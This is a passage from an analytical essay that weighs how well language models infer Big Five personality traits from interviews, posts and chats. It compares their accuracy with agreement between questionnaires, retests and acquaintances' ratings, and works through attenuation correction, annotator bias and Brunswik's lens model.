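| Trait | GPT-4, Facebook posts | GPT-4.1 mini, interviews | GPT-5 mini, interviews | Gemini 2.5 Flash, guided chats |
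|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion | 0.32 | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Neuroticism | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.44 |
| People | 1,000 | 518 | 518 | 33 |

The chats had an advantage over the other material because participants described themselves in them, as they did on the questionnaire. One question was whether the participant would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, which is nearly a questionnaire item about extraversion with a free-text answer. A participant who thinks of herself as sociable will say so in both places, whether or not her friends would agree. Everyone also did the chats first, so they had just described themselves in 20 conversations when they filled out the questionnaire.

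With 33 people, the figures are also very rough. The interval for extraversion runs from 0.30 to 0.77 and the one for agreeableness from 0.04 to 0.64, so we can't tell which trait the model judged better. The paper describes the scores for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism as statistically equivalent to the questionnaire's because tests found no significant difference between the averages. Tests on a sample this small would miss a moderate difference, and even equal averages would not show that the two methods rank people the same way.

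### The correlation of 0.72

Zhu and colleagues at Kent State obtained far higher figures once they trained models on the interviews. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1 mini on the transcripts and self-reports of 80% of the participants. They did this twice with the same settings and tested both versions on the remaining 20%. They also tried a simpler method, using an embedding model to turn each transcript into a list of numbers and a regression to predict the traits from those numbers.

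| Trait | Fine-tuned, first run | Fine-tuned, second run | Regression on the best embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.09 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Neuroticism | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Averaged over the five traits, the fine-tuned model scored 0.41 in one run and 0.36 in the other, about the same as Park and others found in 2015. Its score of 0.72 for conscientiousness is new. The test set was 20 per cent of the 518 participants, or about 104 people, which gives a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.80 for that score, so a poor model is unlikely to have scored this high through a lucky choice of test participants. The second run is less reassuring than it might seem, because it repeated the training but kept the same division of participants. The score for extraversion fell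 from 0.39 to 0.17 between two runs with identical settings, which suggests that the result of a single run may be unreliable.

A correlation of 0.72 is about as high as the correlation between two different questionnaires for the same trait, even though the BFI-10 is an imprecise measure. Zhu and colleagues estimate its reliability for conscientiousness in this sample at 0.69, and correcting for that unreliability alone raises the correlation to 0.86. It would be remarkable if fifteen minutes of talk about firefighting or illness were enough to predict so accurately how conscientious people consider themselves, particularly when the same talk was no help in predicting their openness.

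A more ordinary explanation is that the model scores well by recognising which group a participant belongs to, which would work if the groups differ in average conscientiousness. The participants were pooled from five earlier studies: 103 firefighters, 61 patients with multiple sclerosis, 254 people recruited after an injury or traumatic event, 84 first-year students and 53 adults from the community. The interview questions differed between the studies, and a model can identify a firefighter from a sentence or two.

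Suppose two groups of equal size have average self-reported scores of 2.0 and 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A program that predicts the group average for everyone will correlate with the self-reports at 0.62, even though it can't distinguish between people in the same group.

For group differences alone to produce a correlation of 0.72, they would have to account for about half of the variation in the scores. That is a lot for real groups of people, so the model may well have learned something about individuals too. Researchers could check this by calculating the correlation within each group, much as Peters and Matz did for men and women, or by training on four groups and testing on the fifth. Zhu and colleagues report neither check in the main text. They mention the pooling as a limitation, but only because the findings might not apply equally to every population.

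Some of their other results fit the group explanation better than the individual one. When they trained the regression on smaller and smaller samples, using one of the weaker embedding models, the correlation for conscientiousness rose from 0.48 with all 414 training participants to 0.58 with 82. A model learning subtle signs of a trait should improve with more examples, whereas 82 people are plenty for learning what a firefighter's interview looks like. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the lower correlation with more participants may partly reflect a regression setting they kept fixed, which could also be right.

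The self-reports are also unusual for the two traits that the model predicts best. Participants averaged 2.74 for conscientiousness and 2.63 for agreeableness, below the middle of the five-point scale, and the scores varied widely. People usually rate themselves higher on these traits. Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, used a much longer questionnaire with older adults in St. Louis, whose averages come to about 3.7 and 3.8 on the same scale. Stressful lives or the short questionnaire might explain the low scores. So might a coding error, if one of the five studies had scored these traits in the opposite direction. In that case, identifying which study a participant came from would help a lot in predicting the score, and a zero-shot model, which has not been trained on these scores, would do badly. This is only a guess, but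 comparing the average scores of the five groups would quickly confirm it or rule it out.

*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a regression on the same 518 interviews, also split 80/20, with the same embedding model, text-embedding-3-small. The correlation for conscientiousness was 0.07, compared with 0.48 a year later. Testing on different people would rarely change a result that much. The data can't have changed completely either, since one version of another model, RoBERTa, has identical figures for four of the five traits in both papers. Neither paper explains the difference. Until someone does, or repeats the result on new people, 0.72 is a poor estimate of how well language models can infer personality from an interview.

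### Why the figures differ so much

The trait that is easiest to predict varies between studies, partly because they use different kinds of data. In the studies that Novikov and colleagues reviewed, the highest credible figures were for openness and extraversion. In the interviews, agreement with self-reports was highest for conscientiousness and close to zero for openness with most methods. With posted images, agreement was 0.42 for neuroticism and about 0.2 for the other traits, while with phone logs it was highest for extraversion.

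Longer texts bring predictions closer to self-reports, but only up to a point. In Peters and Matz's study, the first 20 status updates, around 340 words, provided much of the final agreement, and most correlations were close to their maximum long before 200 updates. Zhu and colleagues compared the first 100 words of an interview, the first 1,000 and the whole transcript. Most correlations were below 0.06 with 100 words and highest with 1,000, where the correlation for agreeableness reached 0.22. The rest of the transcript, on average 2,000 words, brought no further gain.

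What people talk about probably matters more than how long they talk. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, which describes a chatbot that interviews job applicants, similarly warns that scoring suffers when answers are short or lack detail about the situation, and recommends questions that draw out behaviour relevant to each trait. Diaries may work because they sample many days. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026), which applies the method of Wright and colleagues to daily symptoms of mental illness, participants described each day's most significant event in a one-minute video. Each entry had only about 120 words, but someone who complains about colleagues every evening is more likely to be disagreeable than someone who does so once, who may just be having a bad day.

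Training on scored examples usually works better than prompting. Park and others' trained models averaged 0.37, compared with 0.29 for Peters and Matz's zero-shot models. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (2025), Zhu and colleagues report that models trained on embeddings of Reddit comments did better than zero-shot GPT-4o on the same comments, even though the prompt told GPT-4o to act as an expert psychologist and listed the facets of each trait, such as order and self-discipline for conscientiousness.

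Trained models lose some of that advantage on a different kind of text. Novikov and colleagues describe an experiment by An and Levitan with one dataset of Facebook posts and another of transcribed speech. When models trained on one dataset were tested on the other, accuracy fell from 67% to 60% in one case and from 61% to 53% in the other. With classes of equal size, these are drops in correlation from about 0.5 to 0.3 and from about 0.34 to 0.09. A zero-shot model has no such training set, so for a company with a new kind of text, the gap between trained and zero-shot models may be smaller than the published averages suggest.

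The questionnaire sets a ceiling of its own. Even a perfect prediction of the error-free score could not correlate with the actual score at more than the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. Zhu and colleagues put the reliability of the BFI-10 at 0.43 for openness, so the ceiling is 0.65, and for conscientiousness it is 0.83. Longer questionnaires are more reliable because the errors in single answers partly cancel out. If a scale becomes k times as long with items of the same quality, its reliability rises from α to

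kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Measuring openness with ten items instead of two would raise the reliability of the self-reports from 0.43 to 0.79, and the ceiling on their correlation with predictions to 0.89. Hussain and colleagues used a questionnaire with 48 items for each trait.

The estimate of 0.43 is probably too low. It depends on how strongly the two items correlate, and the two for openness ask about different parts of the trait. One asks about artistic interests and the other about an active imagination, so a low correlation between them is not all error. Even if the estimate were right, the short questionnaire couldn't explain the poor zero-shot results. If the questionnaire that Peters and Matz used had a reliability of 0.9, GPT-4's correlation of 0.33 for openness would have been about 0.23 with the BFI-10, whereas the zero-shot models that read the interviews scored close to zero.

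It is less clear how much a better language model would help. GPT-4 raised the average on Facebook posts by 0.04 over GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 mini did no better on the interviews than GPT-4.1 mini. Those two are small, cheap models, however, and every model tested so far is well behind the strongest ones at the end of 2026. Studies are published more slowly than new models are released. The GPT-5 mini results appeared in October 2026 but used a version from August 2025. Mainz University's November 2026 press release, *Chatbots with personality?*, describes a study of how chatbots express and recognise personality, and the newest of the seven models in that study was Gemini 2.5. Current models might be considerably better at noticing what a speaker reveals, but they would still be working from text in which some traits hardly show.

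## The comparison: agreement between questionnaires and between people

A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 with self-reports is hard to judge on its own. Novikov and colleagues compared their upper limits for such correlations, 0.42 to 0.48, with the correlations between different Big Five questionnaires, which usually lie between 0.6 and 0.9. Because the programs fell so far short, the researchers advise against simply reading a predicted trait as an estimate of the original one. The programs compare much better with friends and partners, who also have to judge the person from outside.

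### Two questionnaires, one person

In a chapter on the history and measurement of the Big Five, John et al. (2008) report data from 829 people on three questionnaires. The original Big Five Inventory (BFI) uses short phrases such as "Is talkative". The NEO-FFI is a 60-item short form of the much longer NEO PI-R. The Mini-Markers are 40 single adjectives, each rated on a nine-point scale. Soto and John later compared their BFI-2 with all of these and with the Big Five Aspect Scales (BFAS) in a sample of 438 students.

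| Pair | O | C | E | A | N | Mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI, Mini-Markers | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | John et al. |
| BFI, NEO-FFI | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 | John et al. |
| Mini-Markers, NEO-FFI | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 | John et al. |
| BFI-2, BFI | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | Soto and John |
| BFI-2, BFAS | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 | Soto and John |
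| BFI-2, Mini-Markers | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | Soto and John |
| BFI-2, NEO-FFI | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | Soto and John |
| BFI-2, NEO PI-R | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | Soto and John |

Even the lowest figure, 0.62 for openness on the Mini-Markers and the NEO-FFI, is well above what programs usually achieve. It is low for a pair of questionnaires because the two are based on somewhat different definitions of openness. The NEO questionnaires include a person's attitude to conventional values, which adjective lists such as the Mini-Markers barely cover.

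The questionnaires disagree in similar ways about the other traits. The NEO questionnaires treat warmth as part of extraversion, whereas researchers who work with adjectives find that it goes with agreeableness. A kind but quiet person therefore looks a little more extraverted on the NEO-FFI than on the Mini-Markers. For neuroticism, the Mini-Markers give more weight to hostility and less to anxiety and depression, so someone who worries but never snaps at anyone would score lower on the Mini-Markers than on the NEO-FFI.

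The time between questionnaires may also matter. In the study by Soto and John, the students completed the BFAS and the Mini-Markers in the same session as the BFI-2, but the NEO PI-R about a week later. The NEO-FFI scores come from a subset of the NEO PI-R answers. The two NEO questionnaires have the lowest correlations with the BFI-2, which could be due to their different content, the week in between, or both.

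Agreement is lower still when one of the questionnaires comes from outside the Big Five tradition. Pace and Brannick (2010), in *How Similar Are Personality Scales of the "Same" Construct?*, pooled correlations between scales with similar names and found that many were only moderate. The correlations rose somewhat when scales that did not follow the five-factor model were left out. The scales' reliabilities did not differ greatly, so a few badly made questionnaires are unlikely to explain the moderate correlations. Older models often divide personality differently. In the overview by John et al., the nearest equivalent of conscientiousness is "Work Orientation" in one model and low "Impulsivity" in another. These are not the same trait, since a hard worker can be impulsive. Anyone who uses 0.75 as the standard for a program is therefore comparing it with the agreement between questionnaires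 that share a theory as well as a trait name.

### The same questionnaire twice

Even when people retake the same questionnaire, their two sets of scores don't correlate perfectly. Novikov and colleagues cite a range of about 0.67 to 0.85 for Big Five questionnaires, depending on the trait and the questionnaire, from a 2014 paper by Gnambs. *Measurement error in big five factors personality assessment*, a meta-analysis of 848 retest correlations, found averages between 0.69 for agreeableness and 0.76 for extraversion. When 110 students retook the BFI-2 after eight weeks, the correlations averaged 0.80.

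Two different questionnaires completed in one session agree about as well as the same questionnaire completed twice, two months apart. People change a little in two months, and their answers also vary with their mood, which is the same when they complete both forms within an hour.

### What random error can explain

The correction for attenuation, which Lynn and others applied to their Facebook results, assumes that each score is the sum of an error-free part and an error, and that the errors are unrelated to everything else. The numerator of r adds up the products of the two scores' deviations from their means. In a large sample, random errors cancel out there because they are as likely to raise a product as to lower it. But they also make both sets of scores more spread out, which increases the denominator and so lowers r.

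With a reliability of 0.80, the error-free part makes up 80% of a score's variance. The error-free standard deviation is then √0.80, or 0.89, of the observed one. The same happens to the other measure, so

observed r = error-free r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

and dividing by the square root recovers the error-free r. Take a program whose predictions correlate at 0.30 with a questionnaire of reliability 0.80. Correcting for the questionnaire's error alone gives

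0.30 / √0.80 = 0.34

For two questionnaires that correlate at 0.75 and each have a reliability of 0.80, the corrected figure is

0.75 / √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.94

John et al. did this calculation with their own data, and the average correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.93. For extraversion, the corrected correlation between the BFI and the Mini-Markers was 0.99, so apart from random error the two scales measure practically the same thing. For neuroticism, the corrected correlation between the NEO-FFI and the Mini-Markers was only 0.76. Their content differs on anxiety and hostility, and the correction can't remove that difference.

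In both examples, one of the measures is a self-report with a reliability of 0.80, and its error lowers both correlations by the same proportion. That error therefore can't explain why the program does worse than another questionnaire would. Only extra error in the program's scores could explain the gap. For a correction for error to raise the correlation from 0.30 to 0.94, those scores would need a reliability of about 0.13, which would make them mostly noise.

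Programs are more consistent than that when they score the same text again. GPT-4.1 mini's repeated scores for the Kent State interviews had an intraclass correlation of 0.81 or more, and with a reliability of 0.81, the corrected correlation would rise from 0.30 to only 0.37. But this test is easier than the one for questionnaires, because the person's words don't change between runs. A closer equivalent would be scoring what the same person wrote in a different month. If the reliability in that test were only 0.50, the corrected correlation would be 0.47, half of the 0.94 for two questionnaires. Random error thus accounts for most of the disagreement between two good Big Five questionnaires, but only a modest part of the disagreement between a program and a questionnaire.

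The corrected correlation also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. John et al. used internal consistency, which estimates reliability from how strongly a scale's items correlate with each other on one occasion. For the two openness items of the BFI-10, the Kent State team found an internal consistency of 0.43. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* reports that Rammstedt and John found a retest reliability of 0.65 after eight weeks. Correcting a correlation of 0.30 gives 0.46 with the first value and 0.37 with the second. Researchers who correct their figures should therefore also print the uncorrected ones and the reliabilities they used.

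### What two questionnaires share besides the trait

The correction sometimes gives correlations above 1, which are impossible. For the BFI-2 and the original BFI, dividing the correlations by the internal consistencies in the student sample gives values between 1.06 and 1.13. This happens because the formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, but here they are related. The students answered one combined list of items, from which Soto and John scored both questionnaires. Of the 60 items in the BFI-2, 18 are original BFI items and another 14 are revised versions of them. An answer to "Is talkative" therefore counted towards both extraversion scores, so if a student misread the item, the mistake affected both.

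This is an extreme case of a general objection to comparing programs with questionnaires. When the same person answers two questionnaires, both reflect that person's self-image and habits of answering, and the items are often nearly identical, all of which can inflate the correlation. A program that reads someone's posts has none of these advantages, so by this argument it is unfair to expect it to match the agreement between questionnaires.

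Habits of answering explain little of the agreement between questionnaires. John et al. estimated how strongly each person tended to agree with items regardless of their content. People who did so on the BFI also tended to do so on the Mini-Markers, with a correlation of 0.62. But when John et al. separated this habit from the traits, the average agreement between questionnaires was 0.91, compared with 0.93 from the ordinary correction.

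A general tendency to describe oneself favourably can't explain much of the agreement between questionnaires either. Someone who claims every good quality would get high scores for agreeableness on one questionnaire and for conscientiousness on another, so different traits would also correlate strongly across questionnaires. In the data from Soto and John, those correlations averaged only 0.21, ignoring the sign, and some of that may be real overlap between the traits.

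Self-image is a more serious problem because it can be wrong about a single trait. A man may believe he is very organised while his colleagues quietly fix his mistakes. He will rate himself high in conscientiousness on the BFI, on the NEO-FFI and on the BFI again two months later. His mistaken belief raises both the agreement between the questionnaires and their retest reliability, so the correction for attenuation does not remove its effect. *Nuanced HEXACO*, a meta-analysis of a related model with six traits, makes the same distinction by using retest reliability to adjust for random error and agreement between different raters to adjust for the effects of the method. It warns that both adjustments rest on many assumptions.

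### Asking someone who knows the person

Other people's ratings don't depend on the person's self-image in the same way. Soto and John asked acquaintances of 184 students, mostly friends or romantic partners, to rate them on the BFI-2. The table below shows the results next to the agreement between the students' self-reports on different questionnaires. The middle column covers the BFAS, the Mini-Markers and the two NEO questionnaires, but not the original BFI, because of the shared answers.

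| Trait | Own BFI-2, eight weeks later | Own answers on four other questionnaires | Acquaintance's BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.83 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.84 | 0.68–0.88 | 0.69 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.51 |
| Neuroticism | 0.81 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.63 |

For extraversion, the acquaintances' ratings agreed with the students' self-ratings about as well as the students' own NEO PI-R answers did. The acquaintances used the same questionnaire as the students, so differences in content could not lower their agreement. Even so, other people must share most of a student's view of their own extraversion. For openness, the drop from about 0.75 to 0.42 is large. Acquaintances may not know how often someone thinks about abstract ideas.

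The students' self-reports correlated at 0.56 on average with the acquaintances' ratings and at about 0.77 with the four other questionnaires. The gap gives a rough estimate of how much it could matter that the same person filled in both questionnaires. When two measures reflect the same thing equally well, their correlation equals the share of each one's variance that comes from it. So if the acquaintances judged the traits as well as the students did, about 56% of the variance in a self-report is shared with the acquaintance's rating. Another 21% is shared only with the other questionnaires the student filled in.

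That 21% is an estimate of what the objection is about, but it isn't all illusion, because it includes private worries that the person reports correctly and nobody else sees. The 56% isn't pure trait either, because friends have often heard the person describe themselves. The objection is partly right, since a good deal of the agreement between questionnaires disappears when someone else fills in the form. But the agreement that remains is still well above the 0.30 that a meta-analysis found for programs.

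### How much closeness matters

The 0.56 for these students is at the high end. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* (2022) puts the usual agreement between self-reports and other people's ratings at 0.30 to 0.55. For couples, *The Self-esteem Stability Scale (SESS) for Cross-Sectional Direct Assessment of Self-esteem Stability* cites Fletcher and Kerr's meta-analysis of 28 studies, in which partners' accuracy about each other's personality traits averaged 0.43.

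*How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (2015) compared self-reports and informant reports in four countries on 30 narrower traits, such as assertiveness. The average correlation was 0.32 in Germany and 0.47 in Estonia. Correlations are usually lower for narrow traits than for broad ones. In the student data, for example, they averaged 0.56 for the Big Five and 0.49 for their narrower parts. But the use of narrow traits doesn't explain why Germany and Estonia differ so much, since both used the same kind of questionnaire.

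Connelly and Ones studied closeness by sorting raters into groups, from spouses to strangers. They distinguish how often two people see each other from how intimate they are, which includes how much the person confides in the rater. A colleague may see someone every working day for years and hear very little about their feelings. Seeing the person more often made ratings more accurate, but the large gains came only with intimacy.

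Intimacy helped most with traits that are hard to see from outside, such as neuroticism. It made little difference for agreeableness, where a high score is more flattering than a low one. People have a reason to hide their unkind moments, so even a close friend may have less reliable evidence.

Strangers agree least with self-reports. In the earlier research that Connelly and Ones review, raters who knew the person slightly or not at all agreed with self-reports at around 0.30 for extraversion and slightly less for conscientiousness. They were generally accurate about the other traits only when the researchers had set up a situation that brought out relevant behaviour. Raters who started as strangers also did not agree more with each other after watching the person for longer. More footage of the same kind may therefore do little to help a human judge, much as longer interviews stopped helping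 the language models.

In the meta-analysis, strangers agreed with each other much more than they agreed with the person they were rating. People who know the person show the same pattern, but less strongly. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* (2026) describes a study by John and Robins in which peers agreed more with each other than with the person they were rating. The peers' agreement doesn't show that they were right, just as annotators can agree because they all trust a tidy bookshelf.

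### Which comparison fits which claim

If a company says that its program can replace a personality questionnaire, the program should be compared with another questionnaire. It should then correlate with the questionnaire it replaces at 0.7 to 0.8 on new people. This standard applies even though the program had no access to people's self-image, because customers would have got that from a questionnaire. Except for the doubtful 0.72 for conscientiousness, the correlations for the programs described so far fall well below that range.

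A claim that a program judges people as well as their friends do should be tested against informant reports. By that standard, the credible upper limits of 0.42 to 0.48 are ordinary human figures, and even 0.30 is at the bottom of the human range. But that range is wide, so the result depends on which study the human figure comes from. A program that scores 0.40 would do better than the German informants but worse than the American students' friends. A convincing test needs friends' ratings of the same people on the same questionnaire.

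A fair comparison between a program and friends also has to account for the number of friends. Suppose that one friend's rating correlates with the self-report at 0.40, and that two friends' ratings correlate with each other at 0.40. The average of four friends' ratings would then correlate with the self-report at 0.54, because their mistakes partly cancel out. A program could therefore predict the self-report as well as one friend does, but clearly worse than the average of four.

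Connelly and Ones correct the agreement between self-reports and other people's ratings in two ways. The first estimates how well the person's view would match a single rater's view if neither had random error. The second also treats differences between raters as error, so it estimates the match with the combined view of all possible observers. With retest reliabilities of 0.80, the friend in the last example would have a corrected correlation of 0.50 by the first method and 0.71 by the second. Neither figure is directly comparable with a program's uncorrected 0.30.

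Even a fair test of this kind favours programs that learned from self-reports. Such a program is trained to predict what a person put on the form, whereas a friend tries to describe the person. If people who post about productivity tend to overrate their own conscientiousness, a trained program will learn to overrate it too. It would then agree with their self-reports better than an honest friend does, even though its description of them is less accurate. Zero-shot models don't have this advantage because they weren't trained to predict self-reports.

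Connelly and Ones found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. An employer predicting an applicant's job performance might therefore learn more from a colleague's ratings than from a program that perfectly reproduces the applicant's own answers.

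## Why a model agrees more with annotators who saw the same material

Programs usually match annotators' ratings better than they match self-reports. Novikov and colleagues noticed this in the studies they reviewed, where correlations with annotators reached 0.83 for extraversion. They suggest this is probably because the program and the annotators usually judge from the same digital material, so anything misleading in a post or a clip can affect both in the same way. People who fill in a questionnaire draw on different knowledge, such as what they did last week and how they felt about it.

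Novikov and colleagues don't develop the idea further, but simple algebra shows how much of the agreement could be unrelated to the trait.

### Two sources of agreement

Let T be a person's trait, for example conscientiousness. Let S be an impression that the material gives but that is unrelated to the trait. Suppose that both the model's score and the annotators' average rating depend partly on T and partly on S:

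model = aT + bS + error

annotators = cT + dS + error

All the variables are standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two errors are unrelated to each other and to T and S. The weights are then correlations. The model's correlation with the trait is a and its correlation with the impression is b, while c and d are the annotators' correlations with the trait and the impression.

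The correlation between two standardised variables is the average of their product. Multiplying the two lines gives acT², bdS², (ad + bc)TS and some terms that contain an error. T² and S² both average 1. The other terms average 0, because T, S and the errors are unrelated. So

correlation between model and annotators = ac + bd

The trait contributes ac and the shared impression contributes bd. As an example, suppose that a = 0.35, b = 0.75, c = 0.40 and d = 0.70, and that a self-report correlates with the trait at 0.85 and doesn't depend on S.

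| Pair | From the trait | From the impression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and annotators | 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14 | 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 | 0.665 |
| Model and self-report | 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Annotators and self-report | 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |

This model would be among the better ones in the field if tested against annotators, but the same scores would be ordinary against self-reports. Almost four fifths of the 0.665 comes from the impression.

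A developer could raise the correlation with the annotators without the model learning anything more about the trait. If b rises from 0.75 to 0.85, that correlation goes up to 0.735, while the correlation with the self-report stays at 0.30.

The weights are invented, but the two correlations with the self-report are close to those of real strangers and real programs.

### A polished cover letter

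Suppose annotators read cover letters and rate how conscientious the writers are. Some applicants had a language model polish their letters, but they are no more conscientious than the rest. The annotators don't know who had help. They give higher ratings to letters with formal wording and no typing errors, so the polish is an S.

A developer then trains a model on these ratings. Formally worded letters tend to get high ratings, so the model learns to give formal wording a large weight. Training doesn't correct this, because the labels contain the same mistake. Testing on held-out letters doesn't reveal it either, since the annotators who rated those letters were also impressed by formal wording. If the developer had trained the model on self-reports, formal wording would have been unrelated to the labels, and with enough examples its weight would have shrunk to almost zero.

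A zero-shot model has never seen the annotators' ratings, but it has learned from large amounts of human writing, in which people often associate careful prose with careful people. It therefore probably has much the same associations as the annotators before it reads any of the letters.

The prompt can strengthen a model's agreement with annotators who saw the same text. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, the short prompt told the models, "You are evaluating the content of the text, not the person", which made them refuse less often. The long prompt asked whether the style of the text reflected the trait and told the models to consider tone and vocabulary. A model that follows these instructions should rate a polished letter as conscientious, whoever wrote it. But for the student essays and Facebook posts in that study, the researchers compared the models' ratings of the text with labels from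 questionnaires about the writers.

Language models can also make useful cues less reliable. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that, in people's own writing, more conscientious people used fewer swear words and fewer words for negative emotions, and more open people used longer words. The paper concludes that such cues might not be reliable once a language model has helped with the writing, depending on the model and the trait. If the software removes the complaints from everyone's drafts, a disagreeable applicant's letter will be as pleasant as anyone else's, and both the annotators and the program will misjudge the applicant.

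### Estimating the excess

Researchers who also have self-reports from the same people can estimate how much of the agreement the trait explains. If the self-report correlates with the trait at q, it correlates with the model at aq and with the annotators at cq. Multiplying these gives acq². If everything in the self-report except random error comes from the trait, q² is the self-report's reliability, so

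part due to the trait = r(model, self-report) × r(annotators, self-report) / reliability

excess = r(model, annotators) − part due to the trait

In the example, the reliability is 0.85², or 0.72. The part due to the trait is 0.30 × 0.34 / 0.72 = 0.14, and the excess is 0.665 − 0.14 = 0.525.

With real data the estimate is rough, because it comes from multiplying two uncertain numbers. In a sample of 100 people, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.11 to 0.47 for the 0.30 and 0.15 to 0.50 for the 0.34. If both true values were at the top of their intervals, the part due to the trait would be 0.33 instead of 0.14.

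A more basic problem arises if the self-report also contains S. The polish on a letter is unlikely to affect questionnaire answers, but a lifelong habit such as smiling could. Someone who smiles a lot may have been told for years that they seem kind, and come to believe it. Suppose the self-report in the example also has a weight of 0.20 on S. Its correlation with the model rises to 0.45 and its correlation with the annotators to 0.48. The formula then gives 0.28 for the part due to the trait, twice the true value, and the excess appears to be only 0.38.

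There is some evidence that people know how they come across. Malloy, Albright and colleagues (1997), in *Interpersonal Perception and Metaperception in Nonoverlapping Social Groups*, asked 31 young adults to predict how their relatives, friends and coworkers would rate them. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.51 for relatives, 0.44 for friends and 0.39 for coworkers. These correlations don't prove that the participants had learned their self-image from other people. The participants also expected the three groups to agree about them much more than the groups did, which suggests they partly assumed that everyone saw them as they saw themselves.

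Two other problems make the excess look too large. One is that people can be wrong about themselves, and the reliability doesn't include this error. The student data suggested that the trait accounts for 56% of the variance in a self-report. If so, a researcher who divides by 0.77, the agreement between the students' own questionnaires, instead of 0.56 will underestimate the part due to the trait by more than a quarter.

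Strangers may also notice something true that the person doesn't know. A man who constantly interrupts people may think he is considerate. If the annotators and the model both pick up on the interruptions, their agreement will count as excess, even though they are right about him. The job-performance results of Connelly and Ones are a reason to take this possibility seriously. The excess is the agreement that the self-report can't account for, and other evidence is needed to show how much of it is error.

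### The lens model

Long before there were programs to test, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that people usually can't observe the thing they want to judge, so they look at it through a "lens" of visible cues. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers from the number of floors and from the buildings nearby. A cue's ecological validity is how closely it goes with the true height, and its utilization is how much weight the tourist gives it. The guesses will be accurate if the tourist gives the most weight to the most valid cues.

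Judges rely heavily on the polish of the cover letters, but it has no validity as a cue to personality. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) discusses the lens model and Funder's model of accurate judgement, and warns that a cue without ecological validity can mislead the judge.

To put numbers on this, researchers fit two regressions on the same cues. One predicts the criterion, which is the true value or whatever stands in for it, and the other predicts the person's judgements. The lens model equation combines them:

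r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)]

- r is the correlation between the judgements and the criterion, called achievement.
- Rₑ is how well the cues predict the criterion.
- Rₛ is how well the cues predict the judgements.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the best proportions.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained.

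The equation can be applied to personality using data from *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (2022), a meta-analysis of 31 samples with 85,724 people. It used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories such as negative emotion. The 52 categories explained on average 5.1% of the variance in self-reported traits and 38.5% of the variance in observers' ratings. The supplement labels the correlations with self-reports "cue validity" and those with observers' ratings "cue utilization", so the two percentages can be used in the equation. Rₑ is the square root of 0.051, or 0.23, and Rₛ is the square root of 0.385, or 0.62.

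If C is 0, even observers who weighted the categories perfectly would agree with self-reports at only 0.23 × 0.62 = 0.14. A program that learned to imitate the observers from word counts would agree with them at 0.62, and with self-reports at no more than 0.23. The calculation is only a rough guide, because these figures are averages over traits and different samples. Readers who understand whole sentences can also do better than word counts. But the gap is large, and the weights here were measured from data. The category correlated with both self-reports and observers' ratings of the trait in only 20 of the 260 possible pairs of a category and a trait.

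Since 0.23 is higher than 0.14, the imitation could be more accurate than the observers it imitates. This is a well-known result in research on judgement. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* attributes it to people's inconsistency, because an equation uses a cue the same way every time and people don't. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies and found that models of judges were generally more accurate than the judges themselves. For example, when nine physicians estimated the probability of heart disease from patient profiles, models of the physicians correlated with the test results 0.07 higher than the physicians' own estimates did. But when clinicians guessed people's IQ scores from inkblot tests, the models did worse than the clinicians by 0.14 and 0.17. The models' advantage was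 also smaller when the criterion was someone's opinion or a test score, such as a score on a personality questionnaire, than when it was an objective fact.

The same thing can happen in the example with T and S. A model that perfectly reproduced everything in the annotators' ratings except their random errors would correlate with the annotators at 0.81 and with the self-report at 0.42, while the annotators themselves correlate with the self-report at 0.34. Annotators' labels are therefore of some use for predicting a trait. Training on them can remove the random errors, but the model's predictions still mix S and T in the same proportions as the annotators' ratings.

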